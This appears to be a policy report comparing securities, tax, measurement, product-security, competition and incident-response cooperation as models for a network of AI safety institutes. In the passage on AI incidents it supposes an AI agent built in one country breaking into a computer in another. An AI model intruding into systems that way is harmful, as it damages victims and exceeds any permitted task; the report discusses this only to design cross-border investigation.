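The Australian government learned of the intrusion into its health portal only when OpenAI reported it, and no known agreement with the United States would have let Australian officials demand the company's records. Securities regulators used to be in a similar position. The witnesses, documents and money in a fraud case are often in countries where the investigating regulator has no powers, as Silvers (2021) explains in *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board with two of his statistical studies attached. Regulators first dealt with this through bilateral memoranda, then adopted a common memorandum in 2002. Tax authorities relied on bilateral treaties for much longer before most of them added a common instrument in 2017. Both fields can therefore be compared before and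 after they adopted a common agreement, while the AI safety institutes' record is too short for such a comparison.

### How securities regulators came to share evidence

In the 1980s, a securities regulator that wanted records from a foreign bank could ask a court to request them from a court abroad, which might take years. Legal assistance treaties were little better because they mostly served criminal cases, and securities investigations are usually civil. Regulators therefore began to sign non-binding bilateral memoranda, like those between AI institutes. Silvers notes that in the early memoranda, both sides routinely admitted that they had no legal power to share information and said they intended to obtain that power.

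Securities regulators moved beyond bilateral agreements after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because heads of government wanted to trace terrorists' money. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) produced a multilateral memorandum the following year. Mondo Visione's announcement of the memorandum, *IOSCO Strengthens International Cooperation to Fight Illegal Securities*, called it the first agreement under which a group of securities regulators would share information for investigations on an equal basis.

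A signatory can ask any other for bank and brokerage records, the names of the people behind an account, or testimony. The other regulator may not refuse on the grounds that the conduct is legal in its own country, that local secrecy laws forbid disclosure, or that it has no interest of its own in the case. The memorandum also covers how the recipient may use and must protect the material, but no court can enforce any of these terms.

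The IOSCO memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by its twentieth anniversary, when regulators were making more than 5,500 requests a year under it, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Linking all 129 bilaterally would have required 8,256 separate agreements, one for each pair.

Joining the multilateral memorandum is harder than signing a bilateral one. An applicant fills in a questionnaire about its powers to obtain and share information. A team of regulators from other countries, usually nine, checks the answers, and a screening group that meets twice a year decides whether the applicant qualifies. The process takes about 14 months on average. Applicants whose laws fall short have to change them first. DerivSource reported that South Korea and Uruguay became full signatories only after closing gaps in their regulators' powers that an earlier assessment had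 found.

IOSCO also pressed its members to sign the common memorandum. In 2005 it gave them five years to sign or risk losing their votes, and in 2013 it resolved to gradually reduce the influence of those that still had not signed, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). Some governments also applied pressure. India, for example, required foreign investors in Indian shares and mutual funds to come from a country that had signed either the common memorandum or a bilateral one with India, according to Markets Media's *Iosco Tightens Cross-Border Cooperation*.

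IOSCO's permanent secretariat in Madrid has a modest role, supporting the committees and keeping the list of signatories. Officials with full-time jobs at regulators in their own countries vet the applicants, and a regulator that needs evidence writes directly to its counterpart abroad.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still considers bilateral agreements an excellent supplement to the common memorandum, but its staff strongly recommend negotiating new ones only with partners that can do more than the memorandum requires, according to the SEC's *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators*. IOSCO responded to the memorandum's limits with an enhanced version in 2017. The enhanced version covers audit papers and telephone and internet records, and lets regulators compel people to attend interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's regulator, the SFC.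 Far fewer regulators have joined it, with The Asset counting 30 after IOSCO's annual meeting in Doha. The old memorandum stays in force, so those that joined the enhanced version form a smaller group within the larger one.

### What the different joining dates reveal

Regulators joined in different years, and two countries became linked only once both had joined. Singapore joined in 2005 and was linked to Germany that year, to the Netherlands in 2007 and to Switzerland in 2010. Researchers can therefore compare pairs that were already linked with similar pairs that were not. They have measured four main effects.

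| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Silvers, enforcement | Foreign firms listed in the United States, before and after their home regulator applied to join | Odds of SEC action 2.2 to 2.8 times as high |
| Silvers, trading costs | Shares listed abroad and domestic shares in the same market | Dealers' spreads 25% to 35% narrower for shares listed abroad |
| Silvers, investment | Linked and unlinked pairs of countries | 11% more cross-border investment in shares |
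| Lang and colleagues | Firms with and without a US listing, from the same country | $110 billion more foreign investment in those with one |

The enforcement study covered 1,652 foreign firms from 59 countries between 1995 and 2010. The SEC took action in 0.63% of firm-years without the memorandum and 1.92% with it, where a firm-year is one firm in one year. This raw comparison is weak because the SEC also received more money and new powers in the same period. After Silvers controlled for firms' size, trading and past lawsuits, the odds of action were 2.8 times as high with the memorandum. When he also controlled for lasting differences between countries and changes common to all of them in a given year, the figure fell to 2.2.

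The same analysis suggests that a good bilateral agreement can also work, which complicates the case for crediting the multilateral form. A first bilateral memorandum with the SEC had no significant effect on enforcement, but a second one raised the odds 3.1 times, at least as much as the common memorandum did. The second memoranda may have fixed faults in the first. This estimate is less secure than the one for the common memorandum, because few countries signed new bilateral agreements in those years and Silvers had to drop them from his stricter tests.

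The study of trading costs used more than 1.1 million quarterly observations of shares from 2000 to 2014 to measure the spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the spread when they fear trading against people with inside information. Silvers compared shares listed abroad with domestic shares in the same market and quarter, so a recession or new national law that affected both would not distort the result. Spreads narrowed most, by 41%, where the firm's home country had a law blocking the transfer of evidence abroad and the host country did not, which supports the view that removing legal obstacles mattered.

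For investment, Silvers used annual data on shareholdings between countries from 2001 to 2017. In simplified form, his model is

Iᵢⱼₜ = exp(λLᵢⱼₜ + aᵢₜ + bⱼₜ + dᵢⱼ + controls),

where Iᵢⱼₜ is the expected investment from country i in country j in year t, and L is 1 if their regulators are linked and 0 otherwise. The term a absorbs anything that makes country i invest more everywhere that year, b anything that makes country j more attractive to all investors, and d any lasting tie between the two, such as a common language. What remains is a change specific to the pair. Silvers estimated λ at 0.105, and e^0.105 − 1 is about 0.11, hence the 11%.

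Silvers also assigned the joining dates to countries at random 1,000 times, and only 32 of these assignments produced a larger effect than the real dates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result could still reflect two governments drawing closer in several ways at once, though it hardly changed when he added controls for trade, tax and investment treaties, and for the goods each pair traded. He valued the effect at about $1.8 trillion, but that figure is probably too high because he applied the 11% to all cross-border shareholdings, including those between countries that were not linked.

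Lang, Maffett and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment*, studied the holdings of mutual funds around the world. Once a country's regulator had joined the multilateral agreement, foreign funds favoured its firms that were also listed in the United States and therefore supervised by the SEC. Chicago Booth's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit*, a summary of an earlier draft, adds that the effect was larger in countries whose regulators had no previous working relationship with the SEC. A common agreement apparently helps most where regulators were not already working well together bilaterally.

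Lang and colleagues concluded that money had moved between firms in the same country without a net change across borders, while Silvers, who worked on both studies of investment, later found a net increase. His later study is better suited to measuring the net change because it controls for changes in each country's economy. In *Institutional mobility in global capital markets*, Hayes and Silvers (2024) have since also found a link between regulators' cooperation and the volume of deals.

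The evidence is therefore good by the standards of research on international agreements, but much of it comes from one scholar and his co-authors. He listed the SEC as an affiliation on the enforcement study. That study also did not measure the memorandum's drawbacks, such as the loss of financial privacy.

### Why tax treaties stayed bilateral

The country where an investor lives (the residence country) and the country where the investment earned the money (the source country) can both claim tax on the same income. Rixen (2008), in *The Institutional Design of International Double Taxation Avoidance*, asked why governments settled these claims through more than 2,000 bilateral treaties when they had created a multilateral system for trade.

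Nearly every country already relieves double taxation under its own law, often by subtracting the foreign tax from what the investor owes at home. Treaties mainly affect which country gets the revenue. Suppose an investor earns 100 abroad, the source country takes 15, and the residence country charges 30 less the 15 already paid. Each country gets 15. If a treaty cuts the source country's tax to 5, the residence country gets 25 and the investor still pays 30 in total.

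If investment flows equally in both directions, the transfers of tax revenue between the two countries roughly cancel out, and they can easily agree on low tax rates at source. If it flows mostly one way, the country that receives it will hold out for higher rates. The same country can be a net investor in one partner and a net recipient from another, so no single rate would suit all its relationships. Rixen concluded that bilateral bargaining handles this conflict best.

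He tested the argument on 80 treaties with four tax rates each. Rates at source were higher where investment between the two countries was more lopsided. His estimate implies a rate about 5.5 percentage points higher in the United States–Japan treaty, with an imbalance of some $102 billion, than in the Australia–New Zealand treaty, with an imbalance of $2.4 billion. The countries' relative power had no significant effect, and investment, power and wealth together explained only 6% of the variation in rates. Rixen and Schwarz (2009), in *Bargaining over the Avoidance of Double Taxation*, also found that investment imbalances affected the terms of up to 45 German treaties.

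The treaties are nevertheless very similar in everything except such terms. In the 1920s the League of Nations tried to draft a single treaty for all countries. Governments refused but accepted a model treaty, which the OECD later took over, publishing its first version in 1963. The model is not binding, yet almost all bilateral treaties follow it. Treaty negotiators also meet regularly at the OECD to revise the model, and they add solutions that particular pairs of countries have found. Definitions and procedures cause little conflict, because any workable rule is better than none. Arel-Bundock therefore asks in *The Power of Boilerplate* when bilateral tax treaties are "just multilateralism in disguise".

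A shared model treaty can also entrench some countries' advantage over others. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries that invest abroad, and their model favours the country where the investor resides. Developing countries got the United Nations to publish a rival model in 1980, but it differed only modestly from the OECD's and had limited influence. By then the OECD text was the technical standard, and countries that joined the system late had to start from it.

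Rixen also argued that bilateral treaties were enough for double taxation. He found that a tax concession to one country had no strong harmful effect on others, whereas a trade concession can harm exporters in a third country, so governments need trade rules that cover everyone. Tax treaties also needed no outside body to watch for violations, because if a government broke one, the taxpayer who had to pay twice would notice and complain.

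### One instrument for many treaties

Rixen set aside the opposite problem, companies using treaties to avoid tax everywhere, though he accepted that it could push governments towards multilateral solutions. This problem does affect third countries, because a company can route income from them through a treaty whose generous terms they never agreed to. Governments would have had to amend thousands of treaties to stop this, and a treaty between OECD countries had been formally changed only about once every 14 years.

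The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent Base Erosion and Profit Shifting*, first signed in 2017, changes existing tax treaties without replacing them. Each country lists the treaties it wants the convention to cover, and the convention applies to a treaty only if both partners have listed it. It sets minimum standards, including a rule against treaty abuse and a better procedure for resolving disputes. The original treaties still largely determine how the partners divide tax revenue.

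Countries may opt out of most of the other provisions, and if one partner does so, the provision generally does not apply between the two. A few refusals can therefore have a large effect. Ten countries with a treaty between every pair have 45 treaties. If eight countries accept an optional provision, it changes 28 of those treaties, and if six accept, it changes 15. Binding arbitration applies to even fewer treaties because both partners must choose it.

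The United States did not sign the convention, so its treaties still change only through bilateral negotiation. The convention saved signatories from renegotiating each treaty, but a lawyer now has to compare two countries' lists and opt-outs to learn what a treaty requires. This created a need for central record-keeping, and the OECD's staff maintain a database that does the matching.

### Common terms, screening and staff

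Supporters of a secretariat could cite both fields as successes for multilateral bodies with permanent staff. But the table shows that several features changed or stayed the same at different times.

| Arrangement | Common terms | Screening before entry | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities memoranda before 2002 | Varied by pair | No common test | At IOSCO |
| IOSCO memorandum | The same for all | Yes | At IOSCO |
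| Tax treaties based on the OECD model | Mostly shared, with tailored rates | No | At the OECD |
| OECD convention | Shared minimum, many opt-outs | No | At the OECD |

Both organisations had a secretariat before and after the change, so having one cannot explain why cooperation improved. Silvers' comparisons support the same conclusion, because regulators could belong to IOSCO and use its secretariat for years before they signed the memorandum, and the effects he measured came from signing. The staff may still have helped members reach an agreement they would not have reached alone, but the studies do not test this.

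The evidence for screening is stronger, though indirect. Early bilateral memoranda promised help that neither side had the power to give, whereas IOSCO required applicants to have that power before signing. The large fall in spreads for firms from countries with blocking laws fits this explanation. But each signatory passed the screening and accepted the common terms at the same time, so no study can separate their effects. Many countries had to pass new laws to qualify, so pressure from IOSCO and from governments like India's may also have been necessary.

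Common terms brought the clearest saving in effort, because they let regulators form thousands of links without negotiating each one. Tax officials achieved much of the same saving with a non-binding model agreement.

### What carries over to AI institutes

Most institutes would fail a test like IOSCO's. A securities regulator can obtain a bank's records by law and then pass them on, but the British institute can examine a model only if the developer agrees. Of the Network's members, the EU AI Office comes closest to having the required powers. Screening might push other governments to legislate, as it did in South Korea and Uruguay. But the Network would more likely end up with very few members, because it has no voting rights to withdraw and failing its test would not scare off investors.

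The body with the relevant authority also has to sign the agreement. Silvers warned the Financial Stability Board that bank supervisors might be unable to use the IOSCO memorandum in countries where a separate agency regulates securities. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 had a similar cause, because the offices that reportedly controlled British access had not signed the agreement between the institutes. An entry test could at least have included a question about which office makes that decision.

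Securities regulators also need one another often. Of the 3,330 requests they made in 2016, France made 374, the United States 360 and the United Kingdom 329, so the strongest regulators made the most requests. A regulator that refuses a request may soon need help itself. The American and British AI institutes, by contrast, would supply the others with most of the findings about unreleased models, and would lose little by withholding them.

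The comparison fits AI incidents better. When an AI agent built in one country breaks into a computer in another, the developer has the agent's records and the victim has traces of what it did. Investigators in each country therefore need evidence from the other, as in a cross-border fraud case, and if such intrusions become common, each country will sometimes need the other's help. Governments could closely copy the IOSCO memorandum, with one text on what an investigator may request, how the recipient may use it and when to pass it on. Each country would also have to give an authority the power to obtain a developer's records.

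For testing, the tax system is a closer guide because it already combines common rules with bilateral negotiation. The Network could write a model memorandum covering definitions, reporting formats and confidentiality, and leave each pair of members to negotiate access to unreleased models. It could draw on the templates that Canada and the United States have each used. As with the OECD model tax convention, however, whoever writes the text may gain a lasting advantage.

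However, bilateral agreements were sufficient in tax because two governments that divide the tax on an investment do little harm to a third. That condition probably does not hold for AI. If two institutes miss a dangerous flaw in a model or keep it to themselves, every country where people use the model is exposed, and nobody there may notice in time to complain.

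## Technical bodies with and without a secretariat

A model memorandum could give the AI institutes common terms, but it would not by itself make one institute's results good enough for another to rely on. Four groups of technical bodies have faced this problem or a similar one: national measurement institutes, agencies that certify the security of IT products, competition authorities, and teams that respond to computer break-ins. The measurement institutes have a permanent scientific bureau and the response teams have a small central staff, while the other two groups have no permanent secretariat.

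These four bodies are useful comparisons because their work resembles that of the AI institutes. They are not a representative sample, and groups that tried something similar but soon gave up have left little to study. The comparison therefore probably makes cooperation look easier than it is.

### From bilateral agreements to one arrangement

A national measurement institute keeps its country's most accurate standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, and other laboratories calibrate their instruments against them. In the early 1980s, many American regulators accepted only calibrations traceable to the American institute, NIST, which now also houses the American AI centre. This caused delays and extra costs for foreign manufacturers, and NIST had to serve customers from all over the world.

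*The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) describes how the measurement institutes of the major trading nations eased the problem by signing bilateral agreements with NIST, often after the two institutes had compared their standards. NIST had become a hub, and by 1983 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, a group of scientists who supervise international work on measurement, had noticed the trend. The committee feared an "unmanageable web of bilateral relationships" if other countries did the same. It also saw that small countries did too little trade for anyone to give them priority.

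The committee was reluctant to intervene between sovereign states, and it took more than ten years to agree on a plan. In October 1999, the directors of 38 measurement institutes and two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which serves as its secretariat, had existed since 1875, so a permanent staff cannot explain the change, just as it could not for the securities regulators. The BIPM's staff did organise the drafting, though, and the directors went through the text with them line by line.

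Under the arrangement, each measurement institute lists its services in a public database, and the others recognise its certificates for those services. To list a service, an institute must take part in comparisons with other institutes, run an approved quality system, and let foreign experts review its claims, first from its own region and then from others. The directors signed for their institutes, so the arrangement does not bind governments, and a regulator may still refuse a foreign certificate.

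### How a key comparison works

The comparisons that matter most are called key comparisons, and they usually go through the following steps.

1. A committee of leading measurement institutes in a field chooses a quantity to compare.
2. One of them agrees to be the pilot and draws up a protocol and timetable.
3. The pilot sends a stable object, such as a weight or a resistor, from one participant to the next, or gives each a sample of the same material.
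4. Each participant measures it and reports a value together with an uncertainty.
5. The pilot combines the reports into a reference value and calculates how far each participant is from it.
6. The participants check a draft report, the committee approves it, and the BIPM publishes the results under the participants' names.

Regional organisations run similar comparisons for measurement institutes that do not take part in the global ones. A few laboratories take part in both, which links the two sets of results. In one comparison of vibration measurements, four laboratories linked the Asia-Pacific results to the global ones, according to the minutes of the supervising committee's 2002 meeting (BIPM, *91st Meeting of the CIPM*).

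A participant's distance from the reference value is

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref,

where xᵢ is its own result. Suppose three participants find a 100-gram weight too heavy by 10, 14 and 30 micrograms, with standard uncertainties of 4, 4 and 8. One common method gives each result a weight of 1/uᵢ², where uᵢ is its uncertainty, so the most precise results count most. The reference value is then 14. The third participant is 16 micrograms above it, but its stated uncertainty allows a difference of only about 15 (twice the standard uncertainty of dᵢ). It must look for a fault or claim less accuracy in future.

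The formula can affect who passes. With a simple average, the reference value would be 18. The first participant, which was 4 micrograms away with an allowance of 6, would be 8 away with an allowance of 8. In 2002 a group of experts drafted guidance on the choice of formula, and statisticians at NIST objected to it. The committee had the title changed so that nobody would mistake the paper for formal guidelines.

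The AI institutes have an advantage over measurement institutes here because they can copy an open model perfectly, while a physical weight can get dirty or scratched in transit. But measurement institutes agree on what a gram is, and the AI institutes in the 2024 pilot could not have used any such reference value to decide how much care to put into their prompts.

### What KPMG estimated

The best-known figure for the arrangement's benefits comes from a study that the BIPM commissioned from the consultancy KPMG and that the committee discussed at its 2002 meeting. KPMG surveyed the measurement institutes that had signed the arrangement, interviewed leading organisations and used economic theory to consider the effects on trade.

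BIPM's *Evolving needs for metrology* reports that each measurement institute saved about €75,000 per partner on establishing and maintaining mutual recognition, compared with before the arrangement. Together, the institutes saved on the order of €85 million a year. That total is about 1,130 times the saving per partner, which is roughly the number of savings there would be if 34 institutes each recognised all the others (34 × 33 = 1,122).

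KPMG called these savings notional. The BIPM concluded that recognition on this scale would have been "prohibitively expensive" without the arrangement. If so, most pairs would never have paid for it, so avoiding that cost isn't a real saving. Suppose recognition of one partner is worth €20,000 to a measurement institute and would cost it €80,000 bilaterally but €5,000 under the arrangement. KPMG's method gives a saving of €75,000. Without the arrangement, the institute would have forgone recognition, so it gains only €15,000.

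The survey data are another reason for caution, because the measurement institutes that answered benefit from the arrangement and the BIPM had an interest in showing its value to the governments that fund it. Still, the BIPM's whole budget in 2002 was about €9 million, and the gain from the arrangement would have matched that even if it was only an eighth of KPMG's total.

The same document gives a much larger estimate that deserves less weight. The BIPM assumed that the arrangement brought a benefit equal to 0.1% of exports among 28 participating countries, which were worth about €4.2 trillion in 2000. That would be €4.2 billion a year, but nobody had measured the 0.1%. Individual cases are easier to believe. Henson relays the South Korean measurement institute's account of a Korean manufacturer that built two offshore oil platforms for use in Russia. The platforms carried some 10,000 measuring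 instruments subject to Russian control. The Russian measurement institute accepted Korean calibrations because both countries had joined the arrangement, and this reportedly saved $16 million.

KPMG compared bilateral recognition with a multilateral arrangement that had common rules, comparisons and a central bureau, so its estimate doesn't show how much the bureau contributed. The €75,000 figure also doesn't apply to the AI institutes, because their memoranda don't oblige them to accept each other's results, and proving that results deserve acceptance is presumably the expensive part of recognition.

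### Who does the measuring, and who pays

The measurement institutes do most of the work. The database held 898 key comparisons in March 2015, and the BIPM had run 89. Committees of measurement institutes and the regional organisations had run the other 90%. The BIPM maintains the database and the website for reviews, and chairs the committee that coordinates the regions.

The BIPM is nevertheless much larger than it would need to be just to arrange meetings. Cai (2020), in *International Regulatory Co-operation and International Organisations*, counted around 70 permanent staff, an average of 13 full-time-equivalent secondees and a budget of about €13 million. Many of the staff work in the BIPM's own laboratories. KPMG reported a widely held view that the BIPM could speak for the arrangement only as long as it was both neutral and scientifically expert. An office of administrators might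 therefore struggle to win the trust of AI testers.

A treaty and a fixed scale of contributions did not make the BIPM secretariat easy to fund. Member states pay on a scale adapted from the one used by the United Nations, with an upper and a lower limit. They normally set the budget every four years, and one vote against an increase can block it. In 1999 they gave the BIPM broader responsibilities without more money. In 2002 the supervising committee considered asking for about €1 million for building repairs, decided it had little chance of getting the money, and planned to end some of the BIPM's services.

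By January 2020 the arrangement covered 110 of the 193 UN member states, and those 110 produced about 98% of the world's economic output. Participation was uneven. In 2015, European measurement institutes had listed 45% of the services in the database and African ones 2%. Countries that are not ready for full membership can join as associates for a lower fee. The BIPM also calibrates some standards for free for member states that cannot maintain their own. Since 2016 it has trained staff from less experienced measurement institutes, though sponsors pay for most of it.

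### Too much work for a few

The arrangement's main problem has been that a few strong measurement institutes do most of the work. Henson writes that their directors had expected a busy start, but not that the work would stay heavy as the arrangement took in more countries and subjects. By 2002, laboratory managers were complaining about the staff time that key comparisons took. The committee for electricity responded by allowing only one comparison at a time for each quantity. An American member asked that NIST not have to run extra comparisons for participants that had done badly the first time.

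Redgrave (2006) gave a similar account from the British measurement institute in *Practical experience of the CIPM MRA*. Few of the institute's peers had the staff and equipment to pilot a comparison, and some reviews of services had taken years.

Some reviews were also still duplicated. Experts from every region used to review the same claims, though the rules required review by only one outside region. The British institute had already put its accredited services through many weeks of review by international experts, but the European reviewers gave it no credit for this. In the Asia-Pacific region, the reviewers and the accreditation bodies chose their assessors together and used one assessment for both purposes. Both regions had the same secretariat, so the difference came from the procedures each had adopted.

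Governments ordered a review of the arrangement in 2014. The review produced nine recommendations, most of which the responsible bodies had carried out by the end of 2018, according to BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*. A new database put the whole process online in 2019. To stop reviews from stalling, the BIPM and the regions had earlier agreed that a region loses the right to review a claim unless it announces within three weeks that it will do so. The Network could adopt a similar rule for comments on a draft or a test plan without hiring anyone.

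### Security certificates and the limits of trust

A government that buys firewalls or smart cards wants evidence that they are secure, but few governments can examine every product themselves. The Common Criteria are an international standard for such examinations. The maker sets out the product's security claims and pays a licensed laboratory to check them. A national agency supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

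Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept one another's certificates. About 30 countries, not including China, now belong to the arrangement. Some issue certificates, while others only accept them. Committees of members run the arrangement without a permanent secretariat, and each member bears its own costs. Foreign experts watch a country's agency carry out a certification before the other members accept its certificates. Members then reassess each agency periodically.

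The standard has seven levels of assurance. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, where evaluators read part of a product's source code. In 2014 they cut general recognition to level 2, which requires less design information and no source code. They kept recognition up to level 4 only for products certified against a "collaborative protection profile". Governments, laboratories and companies write each profile together as a detailed list of requirements and tests for one type of product.

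The members' management committee said in 2012 that it wanted evaluations to be comparable, reproducible and affordable. The old certificates often fell short because their levels described how thoroughly evaluators had checked a product's claims, and those claims could differ from one product to the next. Windows 2000, for example, received a level 4 certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed its users were not hostile. The search for weaknesses also depended on the evaluators' skill, and the laboratories worked for the makers, who wanted a quick pass.

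The members still trusted foreign evaluators to carry out checks that another laboratory could repeat with the same result, but they had become less willing to accept one another's expert judgement. A smaller group of European agencies continued to recognise higher levels for products such as smart cards, where its members had long experience of one another's work. The AI institutes might divide their tests similarly. They could recognise an automated benchmark run to a common protocol fairly soon, but they would find it much harder to accept on trust an expert's attempt to break a model's safeguards.

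Mutual recognition can also spread a mistake. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in how widely used chips from the German company Infineon generated encryption keys. The chips had passed certification, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A second country testing the same function independently might have caught the flaw. If AI institutes accept one another's results to avoid overlap, they should still repeat some of the most important tests.

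The arrangement mostly checks procedure, by having experts observe how an agency works. In a key comparison, by contrast, several laboratories measure the same object, which shows whose result is off. Regularly having several laboratories evaluate the same product would have shown how far their judgement differed, and might have made the 2014 cut smaller or at least better targeted. The members could have organised this themselves, but someone would have had to pay for evaluations that no manufacturer had ordered.

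### Competition authorities without a secretariat

Large mergers often need approval from several governments. In July 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US Department of Justice had cleared it with conditions. Officials from 14 jurisdictions launched the International Competition Network that October. They had planned the network before the dispute peaked, but the case showed why they wanted more similar methods.

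The network now has more than 130 member agencies and no permanent secretariat. Its members supply the staff and pay for their own work. A steering group sets priorities, and a different agency hosts the annual conference each year. Working groups draft documents by telephone and email, with help from lawyers, economists and other outside advisers.

The agencies have written a great deal under this light structure. From 2002 they agreed on recommended practices for merger review, such as requiring notice of a deal only if it has a real connection to the agency's territory. They have also produced training material and a manual on investigating cartels, and in 2019 they added a framework of fair procedures that agencies can sign.

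The network's model waiver would suit the AI institutes particularly well. Agencies that review the same merger usually may not exchange a company's confidential documents unless the company permits it, which it can do by signing the waiver. An AI developer could sign a similar waiver for each test, naming the institutes that may see the results. A hub would then need one permission instead of a separate negotiation with every source, and the institutes could agree on the form at a single meeting. The developer could still refuse. Merging companies have a reason to sign because they want quick approval from every agency, but a developer has less to gain from an institute that has no power to delay its model.

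Critics object that the recommendations are voluntary and that no independent staff check whether members follow them. They also complain that agencies with money and experience do most of the drafting, and that many of the outside advisers come from law firms whose clients want lighter rules. China's competition authority is not a member. A permanent staff could help smaller agencies draft and could publish a record of who complies, though the largest members might not welcome it.

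The network does not decide cases. In 2023 the British authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and the European Commission approved it with conditions a month later. The two agencies had cooperated for two decades and knew each other's methods well, but disagreed about the deal's likely effects. The companies then changed the deal until the British authority accepted it. A secretariat could not have imposed an answer either, because each authority applies its own law.

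### Incident response teams

In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted a large part of the early Internet. Komaitis (2026) recalls a fragmented response in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, an opinion article that offers the Internet as a model for AI. The CERT Coordination Center opened in the United States soon after the worm. Other networks, companies and countries set up their own teams, and the center did not become a world authority.

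Another worm the following year showed that the new teams needed better ways to reach one another. In 1990 they created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. It now has more than 700 member teams from over 100 countries, including government, company and university teams. Before a new team can join, existing members must vouch for it and check how it handles sensitive information.

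FIRST has a central staff, funded largely by membership fees and conferences. The staff process applications, keep contact details up to date, and organise conferences and training. The member teams investigate incidents themselves and warn one another directly. Volunteers from these teams also maintain common tools, such as a scoring system for the severity of software flaws and the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message.

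Those labels address onward sharing, which the Australian–Canadian memorandum leaves to case-by-case permission. A team that marks a warning "green" allows the recipient to pass it on within its community, while "red" limits it to the people who received it. If an AI institute labeled each finding when it sent it, its partner would know without asking whether the rest of the Network may see it, though a cautious institute could still choose a more restrictive label than green.

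FIRST has been less successful at staying out of politics. As a non-profit registered in the United States, it must obey American law. In 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls, and in 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine. Attacks still cross these political divides, so each excluded team leaves a gap in how members warn each other.

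A secretariat for the AI institutes would face the same danger if it held models or test results in a country whose government could order it to cut off the other members. This concern is realistic, because in June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. The BIPM has some protection because France granted it privileges and immunities under a 1969 agreement. An office inside a national institute, or a company registered under one member's law, would have no similar protection.

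### What central staff added

| | Measurement institutes | Common Criteria | Competition authorities | Response teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | National institutes, with a scientific bureau | Licensed laboratories and national agencies | Member agencies | Member teams, with a small central staff |
| Money | Contributions from states; each institute pays for its own work | Makers pay laboratories; members bear their own costs | Each agency pays its own way | Mostly fees and conferences |
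| How results become comparable | Measuring the same object, plus peer review | Common standard, observation of agencies, detailed profiles | Recommended practices | Common scores and labels |
| Who has little or no part | Countries with weak laboratories | China; countries that cannot issue certificates | China; small agencies in the drafting | Countries without a team; suspended members |
| Main trouble | Heavy load on a few institutes | Uneven evaluations | No check on compliance, no power over disputes | Politics and national law |

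In all four groups, experts from the members wrote the common methods. The competition authorities did this over many years without a permanent secretariat, and the Common Criteria members wrote a long technical standard the same way. The AI institutes also wrote their July 2026 guidance this way. A lack of central staff is therefore a poor explanation for gaps in that guidance, unless the institutes had no experts of their own to spare.

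Central staff were more useful for work that has to continue between meetings. The BIPM keeps thousands of reviewed claims in one database and makes sure reviewers respond. FIRST's staff keep a list of teams and contacts that members can use in an emergency. The AI institutes' closest equivalents would be a register of planned tests and a list of people to call about an incident. Two or three people could probably maintain both, at a small fraction of the BIPM's cost.

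The comparison is weakest as evidence of a secretariat's effects. None of the four groups gained or lost a permanent secretariat at a time that would allow a clean test, and their tasks differ. Measurement institutes, for example, may have kept better records than competition authorities because measurements are easier to record. The failures that occurred both with and without central staff are safer evidence. Strong members did most of the work in measurement and most of the drafting in competition policy, and neither arrangement gave anyone the authority to settle a dispute between two governments.

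## What experts and governments propose

None of those technical bodies can settle a dispute between two governments, and most of the proposals for AI would not create a body that could. The proposals range from cooperation among trusted partners to a United Nations institution that could verify compliance with common standards. They are evidence of what experts think sensible and what governments say they want, but nobody has yet carried any of them out in full, so they are not proof that any design works. The table lists them roughly from the least to the most centralised.

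| Proposal | Main tasks | Staff and host |
|---|---|---|
| Willing partners (US government, 2026) | Cyber defence | None proposed |
| Many institutes with common standards (Komaitis, 2026) | Test models locally and make results comparable | No central office described |
| Incident-reporting pilot (Singapore, 2026) | Agree on categories and exchange reports | None described |
| Paris Declaration (nine governments and nine companies, 2026) | Common framework for tests, public repository, alerts | Not decided |
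| Secretariat for the Network (two think tanks, 2024) | Meetings, working groups, exchange of information | Officials from three to five institutes, or an office with one of three kinds of host |
| Technology stability board (Canada, 2026) | Evaluate models before release | Not announced |
| Containment body (scientists, 2026) | Standards and a record of failures | Not specified |
| UN institution (Finland, Norway and others, 2026) | Standards, verification, convening governments | Not specified |

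Only the two 2024 designs specify who would staff or host an office. The 2026 proposals are mostly more ambitious, but they leave these questions for later.

### Willing partners

The American government wants the least centralisation. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore on 13 October 2026 that cyber security "cannot be turned over to the international institutions or global governance frameworks". He thought such bodies were too slow and bureaucratic, and preferred to work with "trusted and willing partners" who would not wait for the most reluctant country, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

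Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital technologies, took the opposite view at the same conference. He argued that countries could not share information about incidents through "ad hoc arrangements", and pointed to a framework for managing AI risks that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed in September. He also wanted minimum standards for AI testing, like those for accounting, and certified independent auditors.

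Cairncross's worry about reluctant countries is reasonable, and IAPS had raised it about the Network in 2024. IAPS proposed letting smaller working groups take on particular subjects, so that the ten members need not agree on everything. This would keep both the speed Cairncross wants and the common forum.

Partners who trust one another can share sensitive results, which should reduce overlap in their work. But countries outside the group would get little, so participation would become more uneven. Membership also would not prevent conflicts over jurisdiction. Cairncross's own office had reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, although Britain is one of America's closest security partners.

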